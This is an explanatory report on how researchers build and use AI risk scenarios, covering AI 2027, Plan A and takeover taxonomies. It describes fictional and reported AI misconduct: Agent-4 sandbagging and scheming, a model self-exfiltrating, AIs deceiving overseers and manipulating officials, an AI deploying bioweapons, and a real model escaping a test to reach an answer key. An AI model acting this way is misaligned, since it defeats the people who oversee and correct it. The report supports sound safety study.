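# How researchers build, test and use shared scenarios of advanced AI risk

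## What threat scenarios are and why researchers share them

A threat scenario is a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm. Researchers, AI companies and governments write them to decide which dangers to study, which safeguards to build and which policies to adopt. The harms range from large cyberattacks to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some of these groups also want a shared scenario set, which is a group of scenarios that different organisations agree to use so they can compare results. Other fields used scenarios before AI researchers did. American military analysts wrote them in the 1950s, an oil company turned them into a planning tool in the 1970s, and climate scientists now use a common set in much of their research.

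### The basic terms

Writers on AI risk use several related terms loosely, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) become good at finding flaws in software, and hospitals are slow to fix the flaws in theirs.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of how events could unfold from there. In one scenario, the hospitals run the agents on their own networks, find the flaws before anyone else does, and end up safer. This counts as a scenario even if nobody thinks it is the most likely course of events.

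A *threat scenario* is a step-by-step account of how events could lead to serious harm. For example, a criminal gang with little technical skill rents an AI agent, which finds a flaw in a hospital's appointment system. The gang uses the flaw to reach the patient records and encrypts them. The backups turn out to be useless, and surgeons cancel operations for a week.

A *threat model* is a general description of who or what causes a harm, by what means and under what conditions. The gang's attack on the hospital fits a threat model in which unskilled criminals use AI agents to exploit flaws in essential services that repair their software slowly. Many other threat scenarios fit the same model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because in cybersecurity it implies an attacker, and some AI risks involve no clear attacker. Much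 of the writing on AI catastrophe uses the term more broadly, as this report does from here on, to include harms caused by accidents or by an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is or when it is expected, for example a 30 percent chance that such an attack closes an emergency department within two years. A forecaster can get this right without knowing how the gang would get in, and a scenario can be instructive even if it never happens.

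A *risk model* joins the two by breaking the scenario into steps and estimating the likelihood of each step and the size of the harm. Suppose gangs make 40 attempts a year. The agent finds a usable flaw in half of them. In a fifth of those cases the gang reaches the records undetected, and in half of those the backups fail. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, which gives an average of two successful attacks a year. If each one forces surgeons to cancel 300 operations, the expected harm is 600 cancelled operations a year. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the 0.2 applies only to attempts in which the agent has already found a flaw. An analyst who collects the three figures separately and multiplies them can get a badly wrong estimate.

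In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as having the same two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, or source of possible harm, to the harm itself, and risk estimation assigns likelihood and severity. They complain that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what AI models can do. In the hospital case, a model's score on a test of finding software flaws helps estimate the first 0.5 but little else. No test of the model can show how many gangs will try or whether the hospital keeps good backups.

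### Why researchers do not simply count past cases

A car insurer can work out next year's losses from millions of past accidents, but researchers have no such record for catastrophic AI risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order, and AI has caused no such event. The harms on record are smaller, and the paper lists several, including discriminatory facial recognition and AI-assisted disinformation. Researchers also cannot work out the risk from a design, as they might for a new type of bridge, because developers produce modern AI models by automated optimisation on data rather than assembling them from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues point out that observing a model in a laboratory gives no certainty about its behaviour elsewhere.

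Forecasters have trouble for a related reason. They usually start by finding a reference class, a set of similar past events, and checking how often the outcome in question occurred. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI strategy, notes that no such class exists for many of the largest questions. For example, AI that transforms society has never arrived before, so forecasters have no past cases from which to count how often humanity came through safely. The group also collects evidence that AI forecasts have been poor. One analysis found that predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus barely beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. Another analysis, of different questions, found better results, but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. In a large survey of AI researchers, the answers varied widely and shifted with the wording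 of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, the two groups argued for months without converging, and the experts kept their much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

These results are some years old, and forecasters may have improved since. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, and attributes this to the speed of technological change. Researchers disagree about mechanisms as well as numbers. They have proposed malicious use, races between developers, careless organisations and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Convergence Analysis treats it as an open question which of these could plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its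 prospects.

Scenarios can make the disagreement more specific, although they do not supply the missing data. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and at 40 percent have little to discuss if they compare only those numbers. If they go through the same threat scenario step by step, they may find that they disagree about a single step, such as whether a company would notice that its AI system was deceiving it, which they could then investigate. Scenarios also let planners work without first agreeing on the odds, by asking how a given policy would fare in each of several futures. If the policy succeeds in all of them, the odds matter less. More often it will succeed in some and fail in others. Planners then need forecasts again, but on a better question, since, as Convergence Analysis concedes, someone has to judge which of those futures are more likely.

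### Kahn, Wack and the limits of forecasts

Herman Kahn faced a similar problem in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. No war had ever been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, so he had nothing to extrapolate from. Kahn described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in those futures, and adopted the word "scenarios" for these stories.

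Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and wondered whether a business could use it. Shell then planned with a worldwide system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. In *Scenarios*, his account of what followed, Wack (1985) writes that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, "and that is what makes them so dangerous". He argues that because they assume tomorrow will resemble today, they fail when a major shift arrives, which is when a company most needs them.

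His first attempt disappointed him. In 1970 his team took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, gave each two possible values and got four scenarios. Managers could do nothing with the scenarios, which only restated what everyone already knew to be uncertain.

Wack came to want scenarios to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen, which forecasts did not do. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that it has fallen also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at cities downstream some days later. For oil, his team sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income usefully at home. No country ranked high on both. Those with the most oil therefore had good reason to leave some of it in the ground,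 so supply was going to tighten whatever else happened. The team was right about this mechanism, but in its 1972 scenarios it expected the squeeze in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973.

Wack also wanted to change how managers pictured the world, so his team wrote out the future that Shell's expansion plans took for granted. It required huge oil finds in every region at once, producing countries willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. The planners named it the "three-miracles" scenario. But Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and he redesigned the next round to target managers' assumptions. Harvard Business Review (2013) later looked at the company's practice and also wrote that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about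 predicting the future".

Most of the evidence that scenario planning works comes from Shell and people who worked there. This case history is persuasive, but it covers only one company.

### What sharing adds: the climate framework

Shell's planners wrote scenarios for Shell's managers. When hundreds of separate groups study the same future, their results can be hard to compare because they use different scenarios. *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, a review of research on how warming may affect those illnesses, found that the studies had used a variety of climate scenarios and that their results generally could not be compared. If one team finds that malaria spreads and another finds that it retreats, the difference may come from the disease models or only from the futures that the teams assumed.

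Climate researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and since 2009 several of their communities have built a framework with two separate parts. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how society could develop, with narratives about matters such as governance and inequality, and country-by-country figures for population, income, education and urbanisation. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are paths that greenhouse gas concentrations could take, each labelled with the extra heating it produces by 2100, in watts per square metre. The designers chose the five societies to cover a range of difficulty both in cutting emissions and in adapting to a changed climate. *Depopulation and aging*, a study of Croatia's climate resilience, gives the names and approximate populations of the five societies.

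| Pathway | Theme | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Low | Low | 7 billion |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | 9 billion |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High | 13 billion |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High | 9 billion |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | 7 billion |

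The SSPs and RCPs are deliberately incomplete. The SSPs leave out climate policy and climate damage, and the RCPs aren't tied to any particular society. A research team pairs one of each, then adds the policy or damage it wants to study. For example, "SSP3-7.0" combines a world of regional rivalry with 7 watts of extra heating per square metre. Because other teams start from the same SSP, they can all interpret how the result differs from the starting point.

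The main assessment of the framework is *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* by O'Neill, Carter and colleagues (2020). Several of them helped build the framework, so their praise is not fully independent. They counted more than 1,380 analyses that used the SSPs, over 700 of which combined them with RCPs, and credited the framework with making assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) more coherent. Combining SSPs with RCPs also allowed researchers to separate the effect of warming from the effect of social conditions. In one line of work, global exposure to combined water, energy and land risks roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3 than in SSP1, which a study that assumed a single society could not have shown.

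O'Neill and colleagues list many shortcomings in the shared climate scenarios and their use. Many studies paired societies with emissions levels that those societies could hardly reach in the models. Use was uneven, with about 30 percent of studies using the middle-of-the-road society and a similar share using the highest-emissions pathway, whose plausibility was later disputed. People outside research often found worlds without any climate policy unrealistic. The starting data had aged, but every update weakens the consistency that makes a common set useful. Some futures were missing, including ones with violent shocks or unexpectedly rapid progress in technology, for which O'Neill and colleagues give artificial intelligence as an example. They also warn that a common set shapes what people discuss and could become self-fulfilling, and they ask for wider participation in choosing it.

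The community has since acted on part of this. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. The scenarios went through several rounds of review, and a group of more than 80 people advised on them. The new set drops the no-policy worlds. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts its range of warming in 2100 at 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the scenarios it replaces. The societal pathways are still widely used, and the modelling teams drew on them to build the new scenarios.

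AI researchers can copy only part of the way climate researchers use shared scenarios. Climate scenarios supply emissions figures to physical models that calculate temperatures, and dozens of groups can run the same inputs. No comparable model estimates the deaths or loss of political control that would result from an AI system's abilities, and Touzet and colleagues list a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the things still to be developed. AI researchers can still share starting assumptions, and the UK government's set of AI futures is one attempt to provide them.

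### Three forms of AI scenario

Scenarios of advanced AI come in three main forms. One is the single detailed story, and the best-known example is AI 2027, a narrative forecast published in 2025. An author who treated the hospital case this way would name the month, follow one gang and one hospital through the attack, and decide at each step what happens next. Making those decisions exposes gaps in the reasoning, but the story covers only one of very many possible paths.

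A set of alternative futures gives up some of that detail to cover more possibilities. The author might vary how capable the agents become and how quickly hospitals repair their software, then describe the world that follows from each combination. Convergence Analysis cites a simple set by the economist Anton Korinek that varies only when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) arrives. It arrives in about five years, in about twenty, or not soon enough to disrupt business as usual. A planner can test a policy against each future, as Shell's managers did.

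The risk model in the hospital example, with its 40 attempts and 0.05 chance of success, is a causal chain with probabilities. This form is the only one that yields an expected amount of harm, which a regulator could compare with a limit set in advance, but it requires numbers for steps that nobody has observed. Touzet and colleagues still want scenarios and estimates built together. They argue that choosing between competing risks and costs requires estimates, and that without scenarios the estimates leave out whole pathways to harm.

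## Writing one detailed story

AI 2027 follows a single future in detail, down to which company leads, when a rival steals its AI model and how a committee votes on what to do next. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it on 3 April 2025 and has described how it wrote the story. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who came from AI safety and policy work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's draft to make it more readable.

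### One period at a time

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe writing *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period from the present day to mid-2025, then the period after that, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times until they found the story plausible. Starting over let them change an early decision after seeing where it led. They weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the story ended in human extinction. They later added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

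AI 2027 describes 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Many of the story's numbers come from supplementary forecasts of computing power, the dates at which AI reaches key abilities, the speed of progress after that, security against theft, and the goals that AI systems might acquire. For example, AI 2027 assumes that in March 2027 the leading company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run its best model, and calculates from this that the company can run 200,000 copies at 30 times the speed of human thought.

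Because trend lines don't show how a president or a chief executive would react to such a company, the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems as events unfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about this subject. They also collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Max Harms, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, asked in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* for statistics on how the exercises ended. Such figures would help readers judge whether the published story is a typical result.

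Writing this way produces details that the authors don't hold to firmly. They have the US defence department hire the leading company through a specific type of contract, and admit in a footnote that they picked it only to be concrete. The story also rests on less evidence as it goes on. From 2027 its AI systems speed up AI research, so past trends are no longer much of a guide, and the authors think that year's changes could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than they are, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

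The 2027 in the title was the group's modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at publication, meaning the single most likely year for it to arrive. Individual authors' medians, the years by which each thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. The medians are later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it. The later years together carry a lot of probability, although each is less likely than 2027.

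Kokotajlo had tried the method before. In August 2021 he posted "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story that took him less work. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it got many things wrong but predicted several developments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared: models that reason in written steps, spending more computing power while a model answers, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. The list is impressive, but they chose the successes themselves, and nobody can work out a hit rate without a count of the failures. Someone can make that count later if a story is full of dates and events, which is one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues give for writing in such detail.

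### From automated research to two endings

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its rival DeepCent in China. OpenBrain builds AI models that speed up AI research and uses each one to help build the next. A "progress multiplier" measures this speedup. A multiplier of 3 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in three weeks without AI.

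| Model | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Codes quickly but needs careful management |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Almost matches the best human research engineers |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 | Outperforms the best human coders |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Outperforms every human AI researcher |

The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so Agent-3's fourfold gain only roughly doubles the overall pace. A high multiplier also means that research reaches its limits sooner. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out in 36.5 days.

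In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and from then on OpenBrain and the White House believe any delay would help China. A later model, Agent-4, is misaligned: it has goals its developers didn't intend. This results from its training. OpenBrain rewards the model mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a few fields where answers can be checked, the company can't tell honest answers from those that merely look honest. Agent-4 comes to value success and further AI progress, and treats its rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

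Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, a sign that it may have been underperforming on purpose. The evidence is not conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

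In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys it. Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving officials excellent advice. AI 2027 stresses that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to control events. The two superpowers then build robot factories and robot weapons against each other. In 2029, their AIs arrange a peace deal under which both countries switch to a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. Its factories spread until people are in the way, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

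In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions isolated copies, which contradict one another. That persuades the company to shut the model down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, so staff can see what it is planning, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president transfers most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The company builds an aligned superintelligence in 2028, which strikes a bargain with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. People survive and most prosper, though a tiny group controls the AIs and the United States dominates a new world government.

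The two endings are different kinds of claim. The authors wrote the first by asking what was most likely to happen. For the second, they started from an outcome in which people stay in control and asked what would most likely lead to it, and they found this ending harder to write. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

### A scenario that recommends

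In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a plan that it endorses. It describes a world that puts off superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one.

A writer making a prediction asks what is most likely to happen at each step, while one making a recommendation chooses some steps because they seem wise and then asks what would follow. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it does predict what would happen if they did. That prediction would be wrong if the United States and China signed the deal Plan A calls for and secret AI projects overran it, but not if they never signed. The group can therefore include the signing, which many readers will find the least believable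 event in the story, without showing that it is likely. It says only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

Plan A rests on assumptions close to those of AI 2027. Companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and in this story they would do so in 2030 if governments did nothing. No company will have much of a lead, and none will slow down alone. If the race continues, people will lose control of the AIs, and even if the companies manage to keep control, a very small group will hold power over everyone else. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, condenses the plan itself into a sequence much like this one:

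1. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and each declares its computing infrastructure.
2. Every country pauses the training of new models, while companies go on running the ones they have.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". The leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.
4. Each superpower keeps the means to destroy the other's AI computing if it is willing to lose its own, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction.
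5. The United States pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises.
6. Better-aligned models help with safety research and government, until the world is ready for superintelligence.

The pause works only if inspectors can find the chips. Scott Alexander thinks they can. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he points out that most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities. Inspectors could trace most of the others through customer records, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent matters more as time passes because, as hardlyworking1 notes, a longer pause increases the risk that someone develops superintelligence in secret.

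Critics have also asked who would make decisions once the deal was in force. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but calls the plan half a deal, because the plan covers making computing visible and the threat of mutual destruction in detail but has no procedures for making decisions. A more favourable commentary, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes transparency as the regime's main way of settling its rules. Open research would give both governments the same facts about a dangerous new model, but they could still disagree about whether to allow it, and those facts wouldn't determine whose view prevails.

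### Disputed steps in AI 2027

Most critics of AI 2027 have argued that it moves too fast. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets aside the question of speed in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) and objects that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. This fits badly with the scenario's own timeline, in which medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. A world with such medicine should also be much better at stopping a pandemic.

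He works through the biological attack with rough numbers. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate alerts to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out. Constant genetic sequencing of the environment would also make it hard to release a pathogen undetected.

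Buterin makes a similar argument about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could run a superhuman bug-finder on their code before releasing it, and people could use their own AI to warn them of manipulation. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a strong position.

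Buterin assumes that the world's second-strongest AI will be installing lamps and sensors on people's behalf, but in the race ending there is no such rival by 2030. The American and Chinese AIs have given way to Consensus-1, which has captured governments and the media. Buterin himself makes it a precondition that local authorities, and not puppets of the leading AI, run physical security. His disagreement with AI 2027 is therefore mostly about how concentrated power would become. Harms is closer to Buterin here, because he expects several companies to stay closely matched. He doesn't find this reassuring, since he expects rival AIs to bargain with one another and split the resources, as they do in AI 2027.

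Harms accepts most of the story and considers the race ending its only realistic path. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". It requires national leaders to take misalignment seriously, but he expects them to call for better oversight, as they would with human staff. He also thinks a country that rolled back its models would fall behind one that didn't. The ending also requires Agent-4 to wait quietly for the committee's decision. Harms thinks it would see the danger coming, partly because it would have read AI 2027, and would copy itself out of the data centre first.

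Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it possible that Agent-4 would escape, but not the most likely course. They reason that someone would eventually notice an escape, and that an AI that stays put and seems trustworthy gets to design its successor anyway. They also give reasons they might be wrong, including that Agent-4 might find its successor hard to align.

A real case has since made escape easier to imagine. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo recounts how an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company while looking for an answer key. That model was trying to pass a test, so its escape is weak evidence of whether an AI with long-term plans would consider the risk worth taking. The authors defend the miracles more simply, saying that they wrote the ending to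 come out well and never offered it as the most likely outcome.

Harms also criticizes the method as well as the story. A writer who always chooses the most plausible next step will leave out wars, terrorist attacks and criminal chief executives, because each is unlikely at any given moment, but over several years some of them will happen. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of going as written, the chance that all ten do is about 11 percent (0.8^10). Harms adds that surprises can delay AI by more than they can hasten it, so a story without surprises tends to predict events too early. He puts the median date for the events of AI 2027 around 2030 or 2031. Adding a few random shocks to the story would not solve the problem, because those particular shocks would be unlikely too.

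Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that these stories devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science of misaligned AI and then two or three vague paragraphs to the extinction. He thinks they treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the cleverer player can be relied on to win somehow. He argues that moving the material for a machine civilisation around the globe takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught. Vermeer also argues, in the May 2025 opinion piece *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe.

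Kaveh is right about the killing, which takes up a single paragraph of AI 2027. AI 2027 doesn't explain how Consensus-1 tests a dozen new pathogens or spreads the chemical that triggers them. It covers the factories in far more detail. An appendix starts from the conversion of civilian industry during the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent managers could do the same about five times faster. It also calculates that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, so an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double in about eight months. This is a huge assumption, but it is explicit enough for Kaveh to dispute with his own figures. Consensus-1 also doesn't need to hide the factories, because governments have approved them.

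Even if Kaveh is right about extinction, the people in the story still lose control at the end of 2027, before anyone has built a robot army, because they trust an AI that gives good advice. Harms doubts that a superintelligence in that position would need a biological weapon.

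## Sorting accounts of AI takeover into common types

Long before AI 2027, researchers had written stories in which AI systems end up running the world. The best known came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single machine quickly becomes capable enough to dominate everyone. Most of the alternatives attracted attention only after about 2016. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) wrote that most of these alternatives existed only as blog posts and had received little scrutiny. Researchers who feared "AI takeover" could have different events in mind and might favor different responses, so several groups tried to sort the stories into types.

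### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He offers two of the most discussed alternatives, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper begins with a gap between what people want and what they can measure. A political campaign can learn by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice. It can't learn this way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no quick result would show whether it was right. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by making measurable goals much easier to reach. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints, and eventually the easiest way to do that would be to suppress them and hide the force's failures. Companies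 that pursue profit would end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

For a while, people notice these problems and correct the measures. Then the system becomes too complicated for them, so they hand the corrections to AI too, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and educated opinion is divided on whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may be unable to agree on a single day when they lost control.

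Christiano's "bang" scenario depends on what training selects for. Developers search through a huge number of possible AI behaviours and keep whatever scores well. An AI that sought influence, for whatever reason, would also score well, since performing well gets an AI deployed and trusted. Testers who reward systems for seeming honest may only make seeming honest the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers change a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

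Influence-seeking systems would mostly behave well as long as people could recover from a widespread failure. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could then create a moment when recovery is impossible, and automated systems would fail one after another. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored. He doesn't insist on the details, because "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". This is a good argument for thinking in types, since a type covers many specific stories and can be fairly likely even when each story is unlikely.

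### Speed, number and the wrong goal

Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven of these stories in September 2021. They defined AI takeover as a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. They found three questions were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals.

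Clarke and Martin gave two answers to the question about goals. In *outer misalignment*, developers train an AI towards the wrong objective, such as fewer reported crimes, and the AI adopts it. In *inner misalignment*, the AI picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown, even if the developers chose their objective well.

| Story | Change in AI abilities | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
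|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's whimper | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's bang | Gradual | Many | Inner |

The "brain in a box" is the story most readers remember from Bostrom's book. In the "flash economy", a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. Many people enjoy free food and housing for about a year. By the second year they depend on the machines completely and can't stop them from using up the drinking water and farmland.

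Years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote a story with a combination missing from the table. In it, many companies and governments use gradually improving AI until one system pulls far enough ahead to defeat the rest. The race ending of AI 2027 fits less neatly, because its two rival AIs take over together.

Clarke and Martin compared the stories to find what each one has to assume. They arranged several of the gradual stories by how crude the training objective is. In the whimper, the systems work towards a rich mix of human feedback and statistics. In the "production web", another of Critch's stories, they simply maximise output. Clarke and Martin reasoned that a crude objective leads to more visible accidents, because it leaves out more of what people care about. Accidents serve as warnings, so anyone who tells the production-web story has to assume unusually strong competition between companies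 or countries to explain why people carried on despite them. The whimper needs less competition because fewer accidents are visible.

The stories also end differently. Clarke and Martin gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that the AI systems in the whimper story would leave some people alone, although those people would have little power. For the production web, they considered extinction the only likely outcome.

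### Technical causes and paths to catastrophe

In 2022, safety researchers at Google DeepMind reviewed the best-known threat models of misaligned AI and sorted them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

Their two causes resemble outer and inner misalignment. *Specification gaming* occurs when bad feedback in training rewards something a competent, well-meaning AI would not have done. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an AI in situations unlike its training data remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended.

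The team also described two paths to catastrophe. In *misaligned power-seeking*, an AI with an unintended goal gathers power because power helps it achieve that goal. In the *interaction of multiple systems*, the catastrophe comes from complicated interactions among AI systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop.

Placing a story on this chart takes judgement. The DeepMind team put a scenario by Cohen and colleagues under specification gaming, but *Cheat sheet of AI x-risk* argues that it is closer to goal misgeneralisation. Part of the difficulty comes from the definition of specification gaming. As the team admitted, one piece of bad feedback among a huge number is enough for a failure to count, even if that piece probably made no difference.

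Five of the threat models, including Christiano's bang, combined both causes and ended in power-seeking. The chart also had empty cells. The team found no threat model in which goal misgeneralisation leads to catastrophe through many interacting systems, and invited others to write one.

The researchers then asked what would most likely have happened if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. They agreed on a threat model in which bad feedback and poor generalisation together produce an AI that plans ahead towards a goal its developers didn't intend. The AI seeks power to achieve that goal and deceives the people in charge so that they don't stop it. The team did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

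One reader objected that the whimper needs fewer assumptions. People who train an AI by rating its answers already reward answers that fool them, so the AI doesn't need a secret plan. Companies would deploy such systems widely because they were profitable, and the whimper would follow. A member of the team guessed in reply that catastrophes involving explicit deception were about 20 times as likely as misalignment catastrophes without it. He also thought a threat model should be specific enough to suggest a remedy. If an AI internally represents that its designers wouldn't want what it is doing, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge.

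This is a sensible way to choose a research project, but a general list of dangers made this way will favour threats that have a technical remedy. The DeepMind team said openly that it had already set aside catastrophes caused mainly by poor human decisions about how to use AI, but a reader who sees only the chart could miss the exclusion.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five replied, or 56 percent. The questionnaire told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of these explanations:

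- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Christiano's bang:** several AIs that seek influence fail catastrophically.
- **Christiano's whimper:** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War:** developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between people.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war.
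- **Other scenarios.**

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. These figures don't add up to 100 percent because each is the middle answer to a separate question. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each person's answers for the three AI takeover scenarios, the median total was 50 percent.

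The researchers disagreed, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. Depending on the scenario, answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different explanation, the average distance would have been about 28 points. Most were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

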